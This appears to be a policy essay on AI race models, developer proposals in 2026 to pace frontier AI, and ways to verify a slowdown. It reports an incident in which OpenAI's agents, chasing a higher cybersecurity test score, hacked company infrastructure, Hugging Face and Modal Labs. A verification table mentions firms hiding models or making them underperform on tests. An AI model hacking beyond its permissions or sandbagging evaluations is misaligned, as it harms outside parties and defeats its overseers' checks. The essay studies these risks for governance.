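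The firms need so little trust because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If that advantage were smaller, they would need more. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, reads the paper as support for sharing more information about AI development and building tools to verify it. That is right if the tools are good enough, but a modest improvement could backfire if it made firms want to wait for proof that a rival had stopped without making it worthwhile to stop first.

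### Choosing a pace instead of stopping

AI developers can restart a paused programme, but the backward argument assumes that stopping is permanent. The threat of restarting could support an early stop, but it could also support a race beyond the upper threshold.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can each choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving along with the threshold, which carries no risk.

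Before a disaster, a firm's profit is:

profit = e^(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability)

Development costs the firms nothing. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate, *β*, so equal progress raises both firms' profits.

In the simplest version, the hazard rate *λ* is the same at any distance above the threshold. If *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the speed of the safety threshold, two firms that start level at the threshold can expect these payoffs, again in multiples of current yearly profit:

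joint pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

joint racing = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Suppose *r* is 0.15, *α* is 0.30, *β* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.5. Pacing is then worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05), or 10. The hazard rate changes the value of racing but not the value of pacing.

| Hazard rate | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Which can be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Only racing |
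| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Only pacing |

The boundaries between these regions are at hazard rates of 0.05 and 0.15. If both firms slow from racing to pacing, the growth rate of their profits falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Slowing is worthwhile if it removes a hazard rate of more than 0.05. Below 0.05, either firm would do better by racing, so they can't sustain joint pacing.

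At a hazard rate of 0.03 per year, racing is better for the firms' shareholders, even though it eventually makes disaster certain, after 33 years on average. The firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

The upper boundary concerns a firm that slows down alone. If it is level with a racing rival, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival still advances the frontier. If it is ahead, slowing down removes the danger until the rival catches up, but lowers the firm's profit growth by 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.15 a year. The firm therefore gains only if the hazard rate is above 0.15.

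At a hazard rate of 0.08, slowing down is therefore worthwhile if both firms do it but not if only one does. Both would prefer the 10 they get from pacing to the 7.7 they get from racing, but if each expects the other to race, neither has a reason to slow down.

If rivals do start pacing, each can keep the other to it by threatening to race forever if the other ever races. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Fudenberg and Koh also describe a more forgiving version, in which a firm that is slightly ahead waits for the other to catch up, and then both pace.

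However, firms that learned to cooperate might agree on something more profitable but riskier than pacing. With these numbers, both firms could get more than 10 by taking turns to run ahead of the safety threshold.

### A head start that nobody sees

The threat to race works less well if a firm can cheat for a long time before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, during which a new capability is invisible to the rival and has no effect on profit or danger. If the lag is two years, a firm that starts racing can build a lead of (1 − 0.5) × 2, or one unit of capability, before its rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

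In the example with a hazard rate of 0.08, cheating is worth 7.7 with no lag, about 8.5 with a one-year lag and 11.3 with a five-year lag. Pacing is worth 10, so the firms can sustain it only if the lag is shorter than about 3.1 years. At a hazard rate of 0.03, they can't sustain it however short the lag is. At 0.20, they can sustain it however long the lag is, because even a secret race isn't worth the danger.

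Anthropic launched Mythos Preview about six weeks after first using it internally. That lag is far shorter than the example's 3.1 years, but the example's numbers are invented, so the comparison alone isn't reassuring. Some internal models may also never be released to the public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only in-house.

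Research automation makes a given lag matter more because more progress happens during it. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic's models, a six-week lag now hides about as much progress as an 11-week lag did before October 2025.

A cheating firm could also use its hidden model to help build the next one, and so speed up during the lag. That would make cheating more attractive than Fudenberg and Koh's analysis implies, because they assume that a firm's top speed stays the same however capable its internal models are.

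Models can also be dangerous before release. Clark describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's infrastructure and then hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The risk of such incidents gives a firm more reason not to race in secret. People outside the firm can also be in danger before they know the model exists.

### Would automated safety research help?

Firms give up less by pacing if AI speeds up safety research, because the safety threshold then moves faster, and they give up more if it speeds up capabilities research. Fudenberg and Koh fix the top speed at 1, but their formulas extend easily to other speeds. The table shows how the example with a hazard rate of 0.08 changes when automation makes one or both kinds of research 40% faster.

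| What gets faster | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 7.7 | 3.1 years |
| Safety research only | 12.5 | 7.7 | 18.7 years |
| Capabilities research only | 10 | 11.1 | None |
| Both | 12.5 | 11.1 | 0.9 years |

When the top speed and the speed of the safety threshold both rise by 40%, pacing is still better than racing, but a much shorter lag is enough to undermine it. This is because the absolute difference between the two speeds matters, and it grows from 0.5 to 0.7. To keep the difference at 0.5, safety research would have to get 80% faster instead of 40%.

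This result assumes that automation doesn't change how dangerous each year of racing is. If the faster race were also 40% more dangerous each year, the longest tolerable lag would be about 3.6 years, slightly longer than without automation, so pacing would be slightly easier. Automation makes pacing harder if it makes racing more profitable without making it correspondingly more dangerous to the firms.

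Faster safety research also can't guarantee that the firms will keep to a slower pace. In a version of the model where the hazard rate starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as capabilities. The danger then builds so slowly that a firm might not slow down if its rivals don't.

In the earlier model, safety progress comes from outside, so firms can neither fund it nor neglect it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead lets developers use their chips for safety research, among other things. Its main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of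 catastrophe.

If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to about 54%. If they all followed the rule that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. Slowing down helps so much because safety knowledge builds up over time, so developers know more about safety when they reach each dangerous level of capability. The percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, including how much a month of safety research achieves. If automated safety research achieved much more per month, developers wouldn't need as much extra time.

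### More rivals, unknown risks and other people's losses

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms. The backward argument for stopping extends to any number of firms if everyone sees everything, but trust gets harder with more firms because a single one that never stops is enough to keep the danger going. If a firm thinks each rival is 90% likely to be rational, and the chances are independent, it can be 90% sure that one rival will stop but only 66% sure that all four of four rivals will.

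Gan finds that each developer also races harder when there are more developers, as long as the industry's total risk at a given level of research doesn't depend on their number. Each developer then bears only a fraction of the risk it adds, but still gets all the benefit of improving its chance of winning. If one developer slows to the cooperative pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a common rule.

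Gan also describes an extreme form of openness under which developers would choose the cooperative pace without any agreement. If they all published every capabilities finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would speed up everyone's dangerous research along with its own. In practice, developers publish with delays and keep some findings private. Publishing everything would also help foreign rivals.

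Firms also don't know the hazard rate. Suppose the true rate in the pacing example is 0.08 and one firm knows this, but the other thinks it is 0.03. The second firm thinks joint racing is worth 12.5 and joint pacing only 10, so it races. This disagreement can't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where both firms know how dangerous each level of technology is.

The models also assume that any disaster ruins both firms. If half of all disasters hurt only outsiders, the firms would treat a true hazard rate of 0.08 as 0.04. That is below the lower boundary of 0.05, so they would race.

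*Racing to Ruin* assumes that danger comes only from developing new technology. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, firms will care about how much further progress adds to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm level with its rival then stops when the growth rate of its profits falls to:

increase in hazard rate from further progress / (discount rate + current hazard rate)

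Suppose profits grow at 7% a year, the discount rate is 0.1 and each year of progress adds 0.02 to the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is already 0.1, the firm continues only if profits grow faster than 0.02 / (0.1 + 0.1), or 10% a year, so it stops. If the hazard rate is already 0.3, the limit falls to 0.02 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 5%, and the firm continues, because a firm that expects to be ruined soon anyway has less to protect. Waiting until AI is obviously dangerous could therefore make it harder for firms to slow down.

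### When would states prefer a moratorium?

States might be able to impose a pause on their own firms, but they face the same problem with each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

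The table, calculated from the paper's formulas for two equally capable states, shows how large *C* has to be, in multiples of the value of a safe win, before each state prefers to pause.

| Case | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but technology is more uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

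In the first case, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values they are in a stag hunt, where the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive because it reduces the advantage a state gains by racing.

Unequal states can end up in a fourth situation. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and *C* is 2. The leader then pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower races because that is its only good chance of overtaking, so the leader's pause may let the more reckless state get ahead.

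Tan reaches a different conclusion, that even extreme danger doesn't slow a race, because each player in the model expects the same loss from a disaster whoever causes it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win and prevent the catastrophe, so their "moratorium" looks more like a slow, careful race than a ban. If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, a state facing a racing rival would have no selfish reason to pause.

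The 15% risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those surveys didn't ask about the extra risk from racing. The paper also argues that states are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show that any government thinks the harm from a catastrophe would be 1.6 times the value of winning. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the paper, Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the harms.

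### A pause gets harder to keep

In Roussel and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so it can't show whether a pause would last. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that pause their AI development but keep adding chips, and asks how long each would have to respond if the other secretly restarted.

In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader pauses and the follower secretly continues, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. But if both pause honestly, the follower's computing power keeps growing, so it would catch up faster if it restarted later. It could catch up in 8.6 months after a one-year pause and in 5.7 months after a two-year pause. The leader therefore has less time to respond the longer the pause lasts, even though the visible gap between them hasn't changed.

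A country can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. In the example, keeping to the pause is worth 2.5, cheating without a response is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A 32% chance of detection in time lowers the expected value of cheating to 2.5, the same as keeping to the pause. That might be enough to deter a calculating rival but not to protect against a reckless one, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

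As the time to respond shrinks, the countries have to pay for more monitoring to keep the same chance of detecting a violation. After about 19 months, the monitoring would cost them more than they gain from the pause. Halving its price would extend the pause to about 32 months. At the original price, the pause could last about 25 months if the countries did equal amounts of safety research and could verify this, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more to them.

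These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, but the trend is more general. A pause gets harder to sustain if computing power keeps growing while everything else stays the same. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow this trend.

The time to respond is even shorter between close rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Such a pause couldn't begin at the original price of monitoring. The same reasoning should apply to firms. American frontier developers are often less than six months apart, so they may need faster detection than the two countries in Gan's main example.

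## What have developers proposed to do together, and what has come of it?

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined it, but Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published the same month, he argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

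Over the rest of the year, developers asked governments for help and then began to plan an institution of their own. By early December they had allowed more outside scrutiny, but they don't appear to have signed any agreement to develop AI more slowly.

### From Davos to the summer

Anthropic's June essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" rather than for a pause itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the essay as the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal but no brake pedal (Quartz, 2026).

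On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), he wanted it to work like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, rather than like a new federal agency. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

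A week later OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in described earlier. Its agents, which were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, but it was responding to a failure in its own systems, which it had good reason to fix anyway. A firm that pauses because its rivals' progress is also dangerous gives up more and gains less.

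### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), it urged the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was therefore about AI research automation, not AI products in general.

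SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines. A few days later there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026). Many were senior, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

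The statement asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it didn't commit the signatories' employers to anything. OpenAI's own statement of support, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

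Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter is weaker evidence that employees were pressuring their managers but better evidence of what the managers would accept. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any developer from slowing down alone, so they took their request to the government and did not ask their own firms to act first.

Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, makes the best case for such a modest request. He argues that companies and governments might need to slow AI down at short notice, and by then it would be too late to start working out how. So even someone who thinks the present pace is fine can want the tools for slowing down to exist.

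The signatories disagreed about how urgent the problem was and how likely governments were to help. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. If Zhao is right, the signatories were asking for help from the institutions most likely to keep the race going. Amodei signed the letter even though he had argued in January that authoritarian states would ignore any agreement to stop.

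### What Amodei proposed in September

In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly the summer. He expected progress to "still seem fast" even after a slowdown.

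ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, sets out the plan's three parts:

1. Each frontier developer would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could watch how it handles safety.
2. Frontier developers would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The United States and other democratic governments would help them to coordinate.
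3. The democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on. A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

Anthropic committed to the first part immediately, whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment the same day. Every part that would directly slow research depended on other companies or governments.

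The other leaders answered quickly. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI didn't have to wait for a law or an exemption from competition law to work on safety. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, also responded favourably. Google DeepMind's clearest commitment was to the standards body that Hassabis had proposed in July.

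OpenAI's language became firmer over the following days. On 22 September it asked the US government to lead the development of global technical standards (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts*, 2026). The next day Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). In July the company had described pacing as a future need. Taken literally, Altman's standard would stop frontier development, because nobody can show that the risk is zero.

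It is hard to know how much such statements reveal about a developer's intentions. Even in a stag hunt, a developer that has decided to race does better if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint whether or not it intends to follow through. Rivals can learn more from a promise that would hurt a firm that planned to break it. One example is letting outsiders work inside the company, at least if they can see the research and are free to report what they find.

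Amodei argued that countries accepting the speed limit would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other.

The leader may lose more than this suggests. When capability doubles every two months, a six-month lead makes the leader's best model eight times as capable as its rival's. If a speed limit stretched the doubling time to six months, the same lead would make it only twice as capable. The missile comparison works if each country mainly needs AI good enough to defend itself, but a country that wants AI much better than its rival's would lose most of the advantage it was racing for. This should make a speed limit more attractive to China than to the United States.

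### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, pointed out that the agreement between rivals was unusual, but that other forces were still pushing for speed. Critics also distrusted the motives behind it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to go public.

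A slowdown could help a leader, which would keep its customers while spending less on its next model. Safety rules also burden small firms more. If an outside audit cost $5 million, Anthropic would pay less than 0.01% of its annualised revenue, but a startup with revenue of $100 million would pay 5%. Rules against distillation would hurt followers most. In July Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, though he said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

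Amodei acknowledges in the September essay that people accuse Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning getting rules written for its own benefit. But a firm that would gain from a rule can still be right about the danger. In several of the race models, the leader risks the least by being careful, so it might make the same proposal whether it was sincere or cynical. It therefore makes more sense to judge the rules than the firm's motives. A rule would protect incumbents less if it applied only above a high level of capability or charged firms according to their size.

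The most common objection to a slowdown is that if American developers slowed down alone, Chinese ones could catch up, and open-weight models would spread the most advanced capabilities beyond any company's or government's control. By most measures, the best open-weight models were only three to six months behind at the end of 2026. This is a good argument against a long slowdown by American firms alone, but a weaker one against the first part of Amodei's plan, because letting evaluators into the building needn't slow research much.

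The White House also has reason to resist, because it doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. Trump pushed back against the September proposals. He said at the United Nations that the United States rejects global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, but an international limit on the pace of AI development would have little effect if the country with the leading developers refused to take part.

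The administration accepts some controls. After Anthropic revealed in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit old security flaws in widely used software, the government began acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, according to Axios. It is easier for a government to decide to hold back one model because of a specific danger than to slow the whole industry because of what later models might do.

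Investors also have a lot at stake. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that a third of the country's wealth is in the same shares. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing share sales that could break records. A company selling shares has to persuade buyers that it will grow quickly, which is awkward if it has promised to slow down. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. That removes one source of pressure for now, but its existing investors still expect a return.

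Shareholders wouldn't necessarily lose from a joint slowdown, though. If all the leading firms cut research spending at the same time, each could keep its market share at a lower cost. This is also one reason such an agreement could be illegal.

### The plan for a joint standards body

The proposal for a shared standards body has come closest to producing an institution. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing it before Amodei's September essay. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the companies had been cooperating on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on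 AI safety*).

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

The companies had originally wanted the government to take part. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order to create one. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, though some Meta employees had signed the July letter. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

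This left each side waiting for the other. The July letter asked the government to lead because the companies couldn't coordinate alone, but the government wanted them to coordinate first. SAFA is one way to break this deadlock, but without the government's involvement it lacks much of what makes FINRA effective. A broker that leaves FINRA can't keep dealing with the public, whereas a developer could apparently leave SAFA and keep training models as before. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

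The working group has discussed four main tasks:

- supporting outside safety tests before a developer deploys a model
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turning developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards
- deciding who is qualified to audit models and laboratories

None of these would limit how fast a developer improves its models. They could help with pacing, because firms that report incidents in the same way and admit the same auditors learn more about one another. But a test before deployment mostly delays the release. If the developer can use the model internally in the meantime, its automated research continues, and the delay would add to the deployment lag that makes secret racing attractive. To affect the research loop, the standards would have to cover models from their first internal use.

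The group hasn't settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubt it has the resources for all the tests frontier models will need. The names under discussion for senior posts include people who have worked for both parties. 金融界 reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. 李 also lists Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a possible scientific adviser, though the companies hadn't yet contacted everyone on the list.

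Membership matters most for the charge that incumbents are protecting themselves. The first round of evaluations isn't expected to include Meta or most developers of open-weight models, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. These developers would avoid the early costs, but by then three competitors might already have written the rules, including the definition of a frontier model.

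Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an earlier safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, with similar aims. One person who had worked with it told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body to respond to public worry. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. SAFA would answer these critics best by publishing an unfavourable result about one of its founders.

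### What had changed by December

The clearest change in developers' conduct is that they now give outsiders access, as Anthropic did for METR's autumn assessment of the company. But Anthropic redacted parts of that assessment, which shows that an evaluator inside a company can know more than it can tell the company's rivals. To slow down jointly, those rivals would have to trust the evaluator's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

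There is less sign of a slower pace. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, only a month after Epoch AI had been testing their predecessors. The companies may still have kept their word, since they may have finished much of the work before September, and a firm could slow its research on the next generation while still selling improvements to the present one. But Altman's promise to slow down included no public measure for checking it.

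On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, divides the principles into five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The September plan had relied on promises and diplomacy. A law would bind developers that never volunteered, and a careful firm would not have to trust its American rivals. But no such law existed yet, and the White House hadn't been pressing for new AI regulation.

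Amodei still rejects a complete stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second essay. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the essay but thinks it doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much too short to allow this without an international agreement.

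Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and slow to 80% of their former speed, while Chinese developers carry on as before. The lead shrinks by 0.2 months every month, so it lasts two and a half years. At half speed it lasts one year, and in a full pause six months. It would probably last somewhat longer in practice, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. Even so, American firms could gain months or a few years by slowing down alone, but not the many years Lifland has in mind.

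Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A six-month lead would give negotiators about that long before China caught up. Amodei won't take that risk, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes that developers can make AI safe while building it, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

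## How could anyone tell that a developer had slowed down?

The four largest developers endorsed a slower pace on a single day in September (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). By the end of November, two of them said they had already held back. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's article *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). On the same day, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks (InfoQ, *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎*, 2026). Both statements may well be true, but rivals can't easily check them because they don't know when the models would otherwise have been ready.

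Scientific American reported in June that, according to Anthropic, a pause would hold only if developers had a credible way to show that they had slowed. The company also warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Verdict).

### What a limit could apply to

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives. Capability is hard to measure, so many proposals limit something easier to count. The table lists five options, and its entries are partly inferred from how developers work.

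| What the limit covers | What an inspector could observe | How a firm could evade it | What inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Number of chips, power use, length of the run | Use better algorithms, or move work to later stages of training | Size and timing of the next model |
| Experimental compute | Records of what the chips were doing | Label capabilities research as safety or product work | Which ideas the firm is testing |
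| Share of research done by AI | Agents' logs and permissions, staff time | Have people approve AI's decisions without real review | How the firm organises its research |
| Capability of internal models | Test results, date of first internal use | Hide a model, or make it do badly on the tests | Strength of unreleased models |
| Rate of improvement | Scores of successive models on one test | Choose a flattering test, or report models late | The firm's whole trend |

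Laws already use the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, or single steps of arithmetic. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, complained that a template bill from Anthropic's lobbyists set the threshold at 10^25, which he called a hundredth of what a real frontier model needs. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier. If so, the state laws miss some of the strongest models in the world. A threshold of 10^25 might cover them, along with many models from much smaller firms.

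Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today will take 10^26 in about two years. Caputo (2025) also warned, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that many planned laws assumed progress would come from larger training runs just as developers were turning to other methods.

A limit on experimental compute would cover more of the research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of work and details such as the model and the data, and then publish the share that went to capabilities research. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Dean and Larsen concede that a firm determined to cheat could defeat the basic version,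 but they think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the firm's compute, a firm with a limit of 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed.

A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research also weakens as the firm buys chips. Cutting that share from 66% to 20% initially reduces the compute used for this research by about 70%, but a firm that tripled its chips every year would be back to the original amount in 13 months. A limit on the absolute number of chip-hours wouldn't have this problem.

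Firms would have an obvious reason to relabel capabilities research as something else. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore counts doubtful cases as capabilities research, which is sensible. It also ignores work that uses little compute. That makes inspection manageable, but it would miss a small experiment that led to a much better algorithm.

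A limit on the share of research done by AI would target the feedback loop most directly, but it is also the hardest limit to define. Anthropic's figure of 26% counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. If a rule allowed 30%, a firm could let Claude do more than that, have people approve each plan, and call the work human-led. An inspector would have to find out how much thought people gave to the approvals.

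Amodei's waiting period instead limits how soon a developer can use a new model for research. Amodei wants a law that would bar any substantially stronger model from helping to improve later ones for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which still allows safety research. If a developer trained a new model every 90 days and normally used each one immediately to help build the next, a 14-day wait would remove that help for about 16% of the time, and a 90-day wait would remove it entirely.

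A rule that developers must safety-test a new model for a set number of days before using it internally is unusually easy to check. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that developers file a hash of each version of a model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. Changing any weight changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so filing it reveals very little. The auditor could later check that a model in use matched a hash filed long enough ago. A firm couldn't avoid the wait by making many small improvements, because each new model is compared with the last one that completed its wait. The firm could still run an unregistered model on chips the auditor didn't know about.

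A "speed limit" would most naturally restrict the rate of improvement, but researchers disagree about whether that rate has recently changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August, while Anthropic's showed its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line. A firm accused of going too fast could cite whichever result supported its case.

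### Why algorithms are harder to inspect than data centres

Outsiders can often find a large data centre without going inside, because it needs land, a great deal of electricity and chips from a handful of suppliers, but a better training algorithm may be only a few lines of code. If a firm triples its algorithmic efficiency, it can do three times as much work in the same building with the same power, and an inspector who only counted chips would see no change.

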